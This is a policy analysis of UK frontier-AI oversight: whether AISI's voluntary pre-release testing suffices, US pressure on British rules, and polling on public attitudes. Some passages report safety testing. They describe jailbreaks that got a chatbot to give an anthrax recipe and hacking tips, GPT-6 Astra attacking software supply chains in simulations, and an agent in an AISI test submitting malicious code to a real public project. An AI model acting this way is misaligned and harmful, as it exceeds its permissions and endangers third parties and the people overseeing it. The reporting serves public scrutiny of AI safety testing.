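Burnham's ministers say they will legislate if voluntary testing stops being enough. Their position depends on voluntary testing being enough now, and the Commons business committee and supporters of Alex Sobel's bill doubt that it is.

Defenders of voluntary testing argue that a company will show a partner more than it would show an inspector. AISI's scientists can examine a model before release and talk directly to the engineers who can fix it. Under a legal duty, companies might do only the minimum an Act required, and Parliament might need years to update that minimum. On this view, Britain would give up early access to the best models in return for a legal right to worse access.

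Critics reply that access matters most when a company would rather not give it, which may be because a model is unusually dangerous or a rival is about to release a better one. Voluntary testing could work well for years and then fail in such a case. Even when AISI gets a model, the developer alone decides what to do about the findings.

### Which models AISI has tested

AISI had difficulties at first. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, there were reports that developers had kept unreleased models from AISI, and in May 2024 the Commons science committee asked the next government to name any company that had refused access.

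Access then improved a great deal. By December 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) had enough results to publish its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which drew on two years of tests. When Anthropic decided in April 2026 that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In May 2026 Microsoft agreed to work with AISI on dangerous capabilities and safeguards, according to an AISI announcement.

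The table covers the models that have mattered most in the argument.

| Model | Developer | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | After its release in March 2025 |
| Mythos, first version | Anthropic | Yes; findings published six days after the April 2026 announcement |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes; in use in AISI's tests in July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Before its release in September 2026 |
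| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | None before its launch on 1 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Anthropic and OpenAI | Reportedly withheld at launch on 22 September 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Tests under way by 12 October 2026 |

It is harder to find out how long AISI had each model. The Cabinet Office said in September that AISI had tested Astra before release, but did not say how long it had the model. A short test may miss a weakness that a longer one would find.

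### What changed because of the tests

The New York Times watched AISI staff send a chatbot thousands of automated questions until it gave them a recipe for anthrax. The same team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI passes such findings to the chatbot's developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

Safeguards have become harder to break. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules but several hours for a later model, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI probably deserves some credit for stronger safeguards, though the companies also had their own reasons to improve them.

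The tests also help people outside the AI industry. AISI found Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had assessed before, and ministers used the result in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* to warn companies. A bank could act on that warning before criminals had a similar model. Whatever its legal powers, the government could not have given the warning without scientists able to do the test.

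AISI has found serious weaknesses in every leading model it has tested, and companies have continued to sell them. A law banning any model with a known weakness would ban them all, so somebody has to decide how much weakness is acceptable, and under the voluntary system each company decides for itself.

### Narayan's claim and the models AISI did not get

Kanishka Narayan said on 3 August 2026 that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model developed by Western companies, and that only the United States had comparable access (Sandle, *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*).

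Narayan's claim was plausible when he made it. AISI had been testing the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it had an agreement with Google. But he did not name the exceptions, so outsiders could not check what "almost" meant. He also left out Chinese developers. AISI can download many Chinese models because their makers publish them, but by then anyone can download them.

A dispute in June had already suggested that access might not last. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to the US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The dispute took 18 days to resolve. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggested that more restrictions like this might follow.

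Four weeks after Narayan's interview, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had the model, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that Mythos 5 had also been restricted to American organisations and that AISI had still been able to test it.

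Ed Davey raised the matter in the Commons on 9 September. In the reply reported in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but did not explain Anthropic's decision.

Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with AISI until American officials had reviewed them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quoted a US official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model". Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request. If this was the policy for every new model, Washington had not applied it consistently, because AISI had tested Astra before release only weeks earlier.

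Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's relationships still allowed it to test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Focusing on those models is a reasonable use of limited staff, and an updated model may need less attention than a new one. But AISI could not verify Anthropic's own assessment, which suggested that Mythos 5.1 was safer than its predecessor, with severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80%.

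On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph story that the White House changed its mind after he lobbied it. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him accepting that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

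There is no public evidence that the interruption harmed anyone in Britain. But the interruption showed that AISI could lose access to a major developer's newest model with no warning to the public and no right to object. The August claim therefore fairly described a good month but did not guarantee that later months would be the same.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a useful test of the voluntary system because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and the US government was not involved. Google launched the model in late March 2025 without the safety report that critics said it had promised. It called the release experimental and said a fuller technical report would follow when the final version was available (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The public was already using the model when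 a short safety document appeared in mid-April and a more detailed one followed at the end of the month.

On 29 August, 60 MPs and peers accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised their letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. TIME listed the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne and the crossbench peer Beeban Kidron among the signatories. PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025) also carries statements from the Conservative MP Desmond Swayne and Plaid Cymru's Ben Lake. The signatories wanted Google to:

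- treat a model as deployed once the public could use it
- set a timetable for publishing safety reports
- name the governments and outside groups that tested each model, and say when they did so.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). But the company told TIME that it had given AISI the model only after releasing it.

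The MPs and peers were right that the safety information came late. It is less certain that Google broke its word, because the Seoul commitments required openness but set no deadline for a report. They also did not require companies to let a government test every model before release. Google's reply was accurate about AISI's involvement, but a reader could easily have assumed that the tests came before the release. The complaint was about secrecy and did not show that the model was dangerous.

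| Stage | What AISI could do in 2025 | What AISI or a regulator could do with strong legal powers |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Ask Google for the model | Require the model and delay the release until the tests were complete |
| At release | Ask Google to publish its results | Require a safety report on the same day |
| After release | Test the model and suggest repairs | Order repairs or suspend the service |
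| After the complaint | Give its own account of the tests | Decide whether Google had broken the law, and fine it |

A narrower law giving AISI only a right to test the model would have helped less. AISI could have examined the model in time, but Google could still have published its report weeks late. Parliament would also have had to count an "experimental" model as released once the public could use it. Otherwise, Google could still have argued that the model had not been released.

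### Finding a danger and stopping it

AISI published a report on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. In simulations, Astra attacked the software supply chain without authorisation, tampering with software that other organisations rely on.

A simulation does not show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, and AISI may have warned OpenAI privately before the release. But if they had disagreed about whether Astra was safe, OpenAI would have had the final say.

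In an October speech quoted by ITPro, Narayan told AI companies "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks. He could only ask, because he had no power to order them to withhold it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

Testing before release also does not cover models that a company never plans to release. OpenAI could use such a model for months to write software or do research, and AISI might not know it existed.

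Giving a model to the AI Security Institute (AISI) does not remove the danger either. In August AISI reported that an agent in one of its own tests had submitted malicious code to a real public software project. Staff stopped every test within an hour of the alert. They reviewed 122 runs and found 19 cases of unsanctioned behaviour in ten of them. A person had rejected the malicious code, and investigators found no harm outside the test, according to eWeek. AISI has since tightened its security. If Parliament required companies to send AISI more models, it would need to be confident that the institute could contain them.

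### What evidence would settle the dispute

A public register of tests would partly settle whether voluntary testing protects the public. For each frontier model, AISI could publish the date it received the model, the release date, the general findings and whether the developer acted on them, leaving out details that would help an attacker. If companies kept handing over models on time after harsh findings, ministers would have much better evidence that cooperation works.

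Even MPs find it hard to question AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained on 7 September that his committee had asked in July to see the institute and had heard nothing definite for almost two months. AISI then proposed a date when MPs would be away. It gave evidence in October, but it needs closer scrutiny than this because it has no duty to publish its findings.

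There is no publicly known case in which AISI advised a company to delay a model and the company disagreed. Such a case would reveal the most about whether voluntary testing is enough. If the company gave way, AISI would have shown that it can influence a release without legal powers, but if the company released the model anyway, ministers would find it hard to argue that those powers were unnecessary.

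The European Union will be a useful comparison, because it gained powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. If EU officials get models later than AISI does, or see less of them, that would support the case for voluntary cooperation. AISI's exclusive access to Mythos in April already gives ministers some evidence for that case. But AISI is unusually well funded and Britain is a close American ally, so the absence of a law may not be why AISI got access.

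On 19 October, British ministers proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) said it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it more narrowly, as a way to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would still have to consult the industry and make further regulations. If those regulations let officials demand a model after an incident, observers could see whether companies became less willing to show AISI their next model voluntarily.

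## Can Britain legislate without losing American cooperation?

The inspection powers that ministers proposed in October would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world, and most of the leading ones are American. Before Parliament passes binding rules, ministers have to consider how those companies and the US government might respond.

One argument for caution is that Britain could lose early access to new American models. AISI has that access only while the developers are willing and the White House does not object, and a law could annoy either. Donald Trump could also respond with tariffs or limits on technology exports. Miles Saltiel of the free-market Adam Smith Institute argued in the newsletter Economic Affairs that middle powers marginalise themselves further when they regulate alone, and that Britain should keep quiet about international AI rules.

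Supporters of a law reply that American companies want British customers, including banks, hospitals and government departments, and that obeying a short law would cost them less than leaving. The companies also benefit from AISI's tests. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October that Britain was the best country to lead on global regulation. The same companies already work under binding rules in the EU and California. But Britain's market is much smaller than the EU's, so a company that tolerates EU rules might not tolerate British ones.

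### Why Britain did not sign in Paris

Britain and the United States did not sign the declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that about 60 countries, including China and India, signed at the Paris summit in February 2025. Downing Street said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. It denied that Britain was following Washington.

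Britain's stated reasons for not signing the summit declaration are believable. Peter Kyle renamed AISI to emphasise security three days after the summit ended, and the declaration would not have bound any developer. But JD Vance had attacked European regulation at the same summit, so people suspected a connection. TechRepublic reported that Chi Onwurah's Commons science committee asked Lord Vallance, then science minister, whether criticism from Vance and Elon Musk also explained why there was no frontier AI bill. There is no public evidence that Washington asked Britain not to sign.

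### The technology deal

Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal during Trump's state visit in September 2025. It was a non-binding memorandum. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, lists its main subjects:

- nuclear energy and quantum technology
- joint research on AI
- exports of data centres and AI models
- closer alignment of AI policy, and jointly developed standards.

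Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure. The promise to align policy might have discouraged Britain from passing stricter rules than America's, though it had no legal force.

The United States suspended the deal that December. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said Britain had to make "substantial progress" in trade talks before the deal could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. The disputes were about food, industrial goods, online safety and Britain's digital services tax, and nobody reported that a frontier AI law was among them.

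In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the two governments had tentatively resumed work on nuclear power and fusion, according to CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*. The newspaper also said that the AI and quantum parts of the deal were not progressing, according to a summary by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. In late October Kirkwood still called the revival partial and wrote that some of the promised investment had fallen through.

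Meanwhile, the dispute over the digital services tax has escalated. The tax takes 2% of what large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. In August 2026 Washington warned that its threat of 100% tariffs was "not a bluff", and Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Politico, cited by Kirkwood, reported that ministers would replace the tax with a global solution once one existed, rather than simply scrap it.

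Britain has so far kept the tax. In June it also banned under-16s from social media, and the US Embassy warned that the rules would burden American firms, according to Chatham House. These disputes are the best guide to how Trump's government treats British rules on American technology companies. It has threatened severe penalties and stalled a deal that Britain wanted, yet the rules have survived. The disputes may still be an imperfect guide to a frontier AI law, because a duty to report dangerous incidents would not take money from companies, as the tax does, or raise arguments about free speech, as online safety rules do.

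### Trump's rejection of global controls

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI and that the United States would encourage the technology, "not rein it in". He had already dismissed concerns about AI safety as a "hoax", according to Hughes. That month he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, as quoted in the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

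In his speech he objected to international control but did not say how he would treat a British law. He also said the Justice Department would watch AI closely. In October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Washington would find it awkward to object in principle if Britain asked the same companies for similar reports.

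A duty to hand over models would be more sensitive. If Parliament required Anthropic to give AISI a model before release and the White House ordered the company not to, Anthropic would almost certainly obey its own government. British ministers would then have to keep the model out of the country or waive the requirement.

### The Norwegian and Finnish initiative

The day before Trump spoke, countries led by Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations. It asks for AI to remain under human control and for mandatory testing of frontier models before release, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. The 22 signatories included Germany, Canada, Ireland and Australia, but not the United States, China or Britain.

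Darren Jones, who had served in Keir Starmer's Cabinet, called the signatories Britain's "natural allies". He accepted that AISI's special access to American models was one reason for staying close to Washington. But he saw no reason not to sign, and wanted Britain to offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply the declaration. He thought that because the two countries already led the world in voluntary testing, they could agree on mandatory testing, as long as it did not damage companies' competitive position.

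Andy Burnham replied that his plan for Britain's G20 presidency would "bring together welcome initiatives from others", including Norway's. This makes some sense, because a country that has signed one side's text may find it harder to mediate. Before meeting Trump, Burnham had said he wanted to "assure" him that Britain would seek a balance between stifling AI and leaving it without safeguards.

A person familiar with the government's thinking gave a different reason. Burnham's team worried that signing formal agreements at this stage could alienate the White House, according to an analysis from London carried by the Armenian website Mitk. The government may also have had a domestic reason, because the declaration calls for mandatory testing and ministers who signed it would have faced immediate questions about why Britain had no law requiring it.

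In the same analysis Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who has represented Britain in UN work on AI, feared that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain aside. This has not happened so far. In October Britain and Canada agreed to work on common security standards and share more information about AI risks, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. In November Norway agreed that its own AI body would work more closely with AISI on testing, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain can evidently work with countries that signed the declaration even though it did not sign, but neither agreement requires companies to do anything.

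### How companies have reacted to other laws

The EU's AI Act is the closest foreign comparison because it places duties on developers of general-purpose models wherever they are based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code of practice that helps companies show they are complying. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act, but it was still bound by the Act.

Meta had also withheld a product from Europe before those duties applied. In 2024 it said it would not offer its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Its main complaint was about data protection law, yet it still planned to offer the models in Britain, whose privacy law is nearly identical. This shows that the threat to withhold a model is real, and suggests that companies care about how regulators behave as well as what a law says.

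California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. There is no well-known case of a company withdrawing a frontier model from California because of the law. But many of the companies have their headquarters there, and leaving their home state would be much harder than leaving Britain. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how companies behave under it.

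American developers have also asked for federal rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for them in June 2026, the day after a White House order on AI security. A company that wants one set of rules for the United States may still resist another set from abroad. Britain could make its law easier to accept by asking for the same safety documents and incident reports that companies already prepare elsewhere.

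Compliance in Europe or California tells ministers little about whether companies would still volunteer extra help to AISI once a British law bound them.

### How Washington has reacted to other laws

Trump has penalised other governments over AI rules, or threatened to, and the clearest examples are US states. In December 2025 he signed an order against separate state AI laws. It set up a task force to challenge them in court and suggested that federal broadband money might depend on states' cooperation, according to City AM's *US sets AI standard, leaving Britain on the back foot*. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order did not create the single set of US rules that City AM described.

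This is the strongest evidence for the cautious case. A president who threatens the funding of American states over their AI laws might well object to a British one. But a good part of his argument was that companies should not need 50 approvals in one country, which does not apply to Britain. His government's attacks on European regulation have mixed AI with privacy, competition and online speech, so they do not show what it thinks of frontier safety rules in particular.

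The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections may make American policy more favourable to binding rules. They won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, and plan to investigate AI companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most powerful models. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

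If that passed, a similar British law would look much less provocative. But Trahan's Republican co-author has not accepted her changes, and Trump can veto the bill. The Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Trump also keeps much of the power over tariffs and exports that worries British ministers.

### Documented and anticipated pressure

The table separates what Washington has done or threatened from what British officials reportedly feared.

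| Date | What happened | Subject | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Documented** | | | |
| February 2025 | Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose rules "discriminate" against American firms | Digital taxes and regulation | White House memorandum |
| December 2025 | Washington suspended the technology deal | Trade, digital tax and online safety | Kratsios's public statement; press reports on the disputes |
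| August 2026 | Washington repeated its threat of 100% tariffs | Digital services tax | Public warning |
| September 2026 | The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI | Security of American systems | Officials in both countries |
| **Anticipated** | | | |
| February 2025 | Ministers delayed the frontier AI bill | Possible American backlash | Anonymous Labour sources |
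| July 2026 | Diplomats reassured Trump officials that Burnham would not target American technology firms | Burnham's technology policy | PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026) |
| September 2026 | Burnham's team worried about signing formal AI agreements | Relations with the White House | One anonymous source |

None of the documented cases was a response to a proposed British law on frontier AI. That may mean the danger is exaggerated, or that Britain avoided a confrontation by never publishing a bill.

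The September request is awkward for both sides of the argument. Britain had no frontier AI law and had stayed out of the Norwegian and Finnish initiative, but the White House still interrupted AISI's access. Mint quoted an American official's explanation, "Because they're American companies". On the other hand, Washington reversed the decision within weeks, after Kanishka Narayan lobbied it, which suggests that good relations help. He might have had a less sympathetic hearing during a dispute over a new British law. The two countries also announced their defence AI partnership that same week, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026), so Britain can lose American cooperation in one area and keep it in another.

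Ministers could learn more without passing a law. If they consulted on a draft bill, companies would have to say whether they objected to incident reports, outside checks or compulsory access, and the American government could respond to a specific text. Ministers could also tell a select committee, in private if necessary, whether any American official had threatened consequences if Britain passed a frontier AI law.

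Europe may provide a harder test. If the EU fines an American developer for breaking the AI Act's safety rules, Trump will have to decide whether to retaliate. A retaliatory tariff would show that ministers' fears were realistic, at least for a law with large fines. If he did nothing and developers kept releasing their models in Europe, it would be much harder to argue that Britain would lose American cooperation by passing a shorter law.

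## Do voters divide by party over AI risk?

Polls from 2025 and 2026 consistently show that most British adults worry about AI and want stricter rules for it. Few published results break down answers about AI by vote, so whether voters divide by party is harder to tell. The available figures suggest that left and right differ little over regulation in general, but that party supporters differ a good deal when the question involves tax.

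### Concern about AI and support for rules

In December 2025 YouGov polled 1,287 adults, and 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, though only 29% were "very concerned". Opinium polled 2,000 people in April 2026 for King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). Seven in ten were worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created.

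The most careful survey on AI rules is one the research organisation NatCen ran in November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes. It used a probability-based panel, meaning NatCen picks people at random instead of relying on volunteers, according to NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* The survey asked 3,513 people what would make them more comfortable with AI and let them choose several answers. Laws and regulations were chosen by 72%, up from 62% in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025).

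That result shows that laws would reassure people, which is slightly different from showing that people demand them. The question also didn't ask respondents to weigh laws against any drawbacks. But groups with other aims accept the basic finding. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, which argues for faster adoption, also links comfort with AI to safeguards.

Opinium asked about regulation more directly in September 2026, and 69% of adults wanted more regulation of AI while 6% wanted less, as reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. The poll followed several weeks of public warnings from people inside the industry, so support may fall back when the warnings get less coverage.

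### Support for banning superintelligence

YouGov has twice polled people about superintelligence for ControlAI, the campaign group that later wrote Alex Sobel's bill. In October 2023, 60% of respondents thought public policy should prevent superintelligence from emerging (ControlAI, *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation*, 2023). In January 2025, 60% of 2,344 adults supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than people (ControlAI, *2025 Poll Results*, 2025). If the two questions were similar, support did not grow in those 15 months.

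A campaign group can choose questions that suit it even when a reputable pollster finds the respondents. ControlAI's summary of the 2025 poll does not give the full questions, but its description of one suggests leading wording. Respondents compared "the current unregulated approach" with government supervision "designed to prevent potential dangers", and few people would choose the former. The poll also found 87% support for a "safety regime", which hardly anyone has a reason to oppose. The 60% figure is more useful because a ban is a definite policy, although the summary gives no indication that respondents heard about its possible drawbacks.

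Other polls have found less support for stopping AI development. When Opinium offered several options in September 2026, 18% wanted to stop development and 37% wanted to pause the most powerful systems until there were stronger safeguards. That month Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries, including Britain, for Politico. In each country, 45% to 51% favoured a pause and 31% to 40% wanted to continue, according to the Ukrainian-language site Irtafax. None of these questions described Sobel's bill, with its life sentences and its ban on automated AI research, so the results don't show whether the public supports it.

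### Trust in companies and government

TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reported that 59% of Britons had an unfavourable opinion of AI companies, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers. In a late 2025 poll of 1,928 adults for the Ada Lovelace Institute, 51% did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest.

Trust in government is not much higher. In an Opinium survey of more than 2,000 adults for the innovation charity Nesta, only 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*). In the Ada Lovelace poll, 84% were concerned that ministers would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys from several countries, also found that people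 support regulation but have limited trust in those who would carry it out.

These answers make voluntary testing, which depends on companies' goodwill, harder to defend, but they don't show that voters want ministers to take every decision. In the Ada Lovelace poll, 89% thought it important that AI regulation be independent. The Commons business committee's proposal for a separate regulator fits that view better than Sobel's bill, which gives the main powers to the home secretary.

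### How the wording changes the answer

The Ada Lovelace poll illustrates how much wording matters. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that 89% agreed AI products "should not be rolled out until they are proved to be safe", even if this slowed things down, while 38% agreed it was important to keep up with other countries on AI "even if this means lighter rules".

The two figures add up to 127%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 27% of respondents agreed with both statements. They wanted proof of safety before any product went on sale, but would also accept lighter rules to keep up with other countries. They may not have noticed the conflict. Disagreeing with the first statement sounds like supporting unsafe products, and the second raises the fear of falling behind.

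Mentioning money has a smaller effect. Parker reports that almost three-quarters wanted limits or bans on "some uses of AI" for ethical or social reasons, even if that meant giving up an economic gain. That is still a large majority, but it is lower than 89%, and "some uses" is easy to agree to. The statements differ in more than their mention of cost, so a proper test would ask half the sample about a safety rule and the other half the same question with a cost added.

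The result is much closer when people have to choose between speed and responsibility. In 2024 Public First polled over 2,000 adults for ITIF, a think tank sympathetic to the technology industry. According to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), 43% put responsible development ahead of speed, while 39% wanted to move fast and stay at the frontier. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants stronger regulation, found overwhelming support for caution in its own poll. Both organisations used reputable methods, and each got a result that supported its position.

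### Party compared with age, education and use of AI

The clearest published gap between party supporters concerns a tax on work that AI does in place of people. In YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK?*, 47% supported such a tax and 20% opposed it. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green in 2024, compared with 38% among Conservative voters. Among Reform voters, 34% supported the tax and 31% opposed it. But parties have argued about taxing business for generations, so the gap may reflect views on tax more than views on AI.

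Regulation divides people less. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, reanalysed the NatCen survey by comparing the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third. Laws would make 76% of the left-wing group and 70% of the right-wing group more comfortable with AI. The gap between libertarians and authoritarians was slightly larger, with libertarians keener on laws. These differences were small but remained after the researchers allowed for income, age, education, ethnicity and digital skills. Digital skills mattered more, as people with basic skills had about 70% higher odds of choosing laws than people with none.

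Political values had more influence on opinions about particular uses of AI. Respondents on the right thought the benefits of using AI to decide welfare claims slightly outweighed their concerns, while those on the left thought the opposite. The two groups were almost equally positive about using AI to detect cancer. Voters may therefore argue more about what the state does with AI than about whether Parliament should regulate it.

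Voters divide at least as widely by age and AI use as by party. The Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* found that one in three adults, and nearly half of those under 50, thought AI could put their job at risk. People who never use AI are far more hostile to AI companies than people who use it every day.

| Question | Higher group | Comparison group | Gap in points | Source |
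|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws would make me more comfortable with AI | Left-wing, 76% | Right-wing, 70% | 6 | Sippy and colleagues |
| Laws would make me more comfortable with AI | Libertarian, 77% | Authoritarian, 67% | 10 | Sippy and colleagues |
| AI could put my job at risk | Under-50s, nearly half | All adults, one-third | About 15 | Work Foundation |
| Concerned about police facial recognition | Black respondents, 57% | All adults, 39% | 18 | Sippy and colleagues |
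| Support a tax on AI | Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters, 55–58% | Reform voters, 34% | 21–24 | YouGov |
| Unfavourable opinion of AI companies | Non-users, 76% | Daily users, 34% | 42 | TechRadar |

TechRadar reported that opinions of AI companies differed much less by party or sex than by AI use. People who dislike a technology tend to avoid it, so this does not prove that using AI changes people's minds. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reported that Labour supporters were the heaviest users of AI assistants in a Freshwater Strategy poll of June 2026. A fair test of party differences would therefore compare Labour and Reform supporters who use AI equally often.

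Education has no consistent effect on attitudes to AI. In the NatCen survey, graduates were more positive than non-graduates about driverless cars and robotic carers but less positive about police facial recognition.

Left-wing and right-wing values are also an imperfect substitute for party. Reform's voters tend to be socially conservative, so the 10-point gap between libertarians and authoritarians may be a better guide to their views than the 6-point gap between left and right. Even polls that record votes give imprecise results for smaller parties. Verian's *Artificial intelligence January 2026* (2026) calculated that 46% of adults did not vote in 2024 and only 8% voted Reform. A poll of 2,000 people with that make-up would include about 160 Reform voters, and chance could move their result by some eight points in either direction. The poll would also not identify people who have moved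 to Reform or the Greens since 2024, unless the pollster asked how they would vote now.

There is even less evidence on MPs' views. The closest thing to a recent count by party is the list of MPs who signed ControlAI's statement, but it is a poor substitute for a survey because signing also depended on whether the campaign approached an MP and how free that MP felt to speak.

### Whether AI changes how people vote

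There is little evidence that voters divide by party over AI risk. In August 2025 the Office for National Statistics asked adults to name the important issues facing the country, and 87% chose the cost of living, 82% the NHS and 70% the economy (ONS, 2025). AI was not among the top three, although people could choose several issues. The survey came before the attacks on Hugging Face and the Department for Work and Pensions, so AI may matter more to voters now.

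YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025 for Diffusion's *UK Compass*, which is partly a guide to political messaging. People who had stopped supporting Labour were more worried about AI than those who still supported it. AI may not be why they left, since people who have lost faith in the government may also trust it less to manage a new technology.

Diffusion found one issue that might cost Labour votes. The public was almost evenly divided on whether the NHS should share patient data with technology companies to improve services. Labour's remaining voters tended to support sharing, while those it had lost tended to oppose it and felt more strongly. An opposition party could campaign on that much more easily than on a dispute over testing frontier models.

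### Agreement, or an issue the parties have not contested

Voters may really broadly agree on regulation. Conservatives and socialists can both fear a machine that nobody controls, and neither has an obvious reason to trust Meta or OpenAI. Voters on the left and right gave similar answers, and ControlAI, a campaign group, claimed in 2023 that opinion did not divide along party lines. Politico's poll also found caution among supporters of different parties, especially in Europe and Canada.

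Alternatively, voters may agree because their parties have not yet asked them to take sides. Ed Davey wants a pause on superintelligence, but Kemi Badenoch has neither backed nor opposed binding rules, and Nigel Farage has not adopted Danny Kruger's ideas. MPs have never voted on a frontier AI bill. Diffusion's tests of political messages suggest that how politicians present the issue could matter. The only message that appealed to both Green and Reform voters was that regulation would rein in billionaires, so they may share a dislike of billionaires more than a view of AI's dangers.

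American politicians have taken clearer sides on AI risk than British ones, so American polling offers a partial comparison. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 58% of left-wing voters and 44% of right-wing voters wanted to pause AI development. Slightly more right-wing voters favoured a pause than opposed one, although Donald Trump had rejected Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. If Britain followed this pattern, a dispute between the parties would widen the gap between their voters, but both groups would still share some concern. However, American voters might have disagreed even if their leaders had said nothing.

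The evidence that voters agree is strongest for the general principle that someone independent should check AI before it harms people. It is much weaker for any particular law, because support changes so much when a question mentions tax or international competition.

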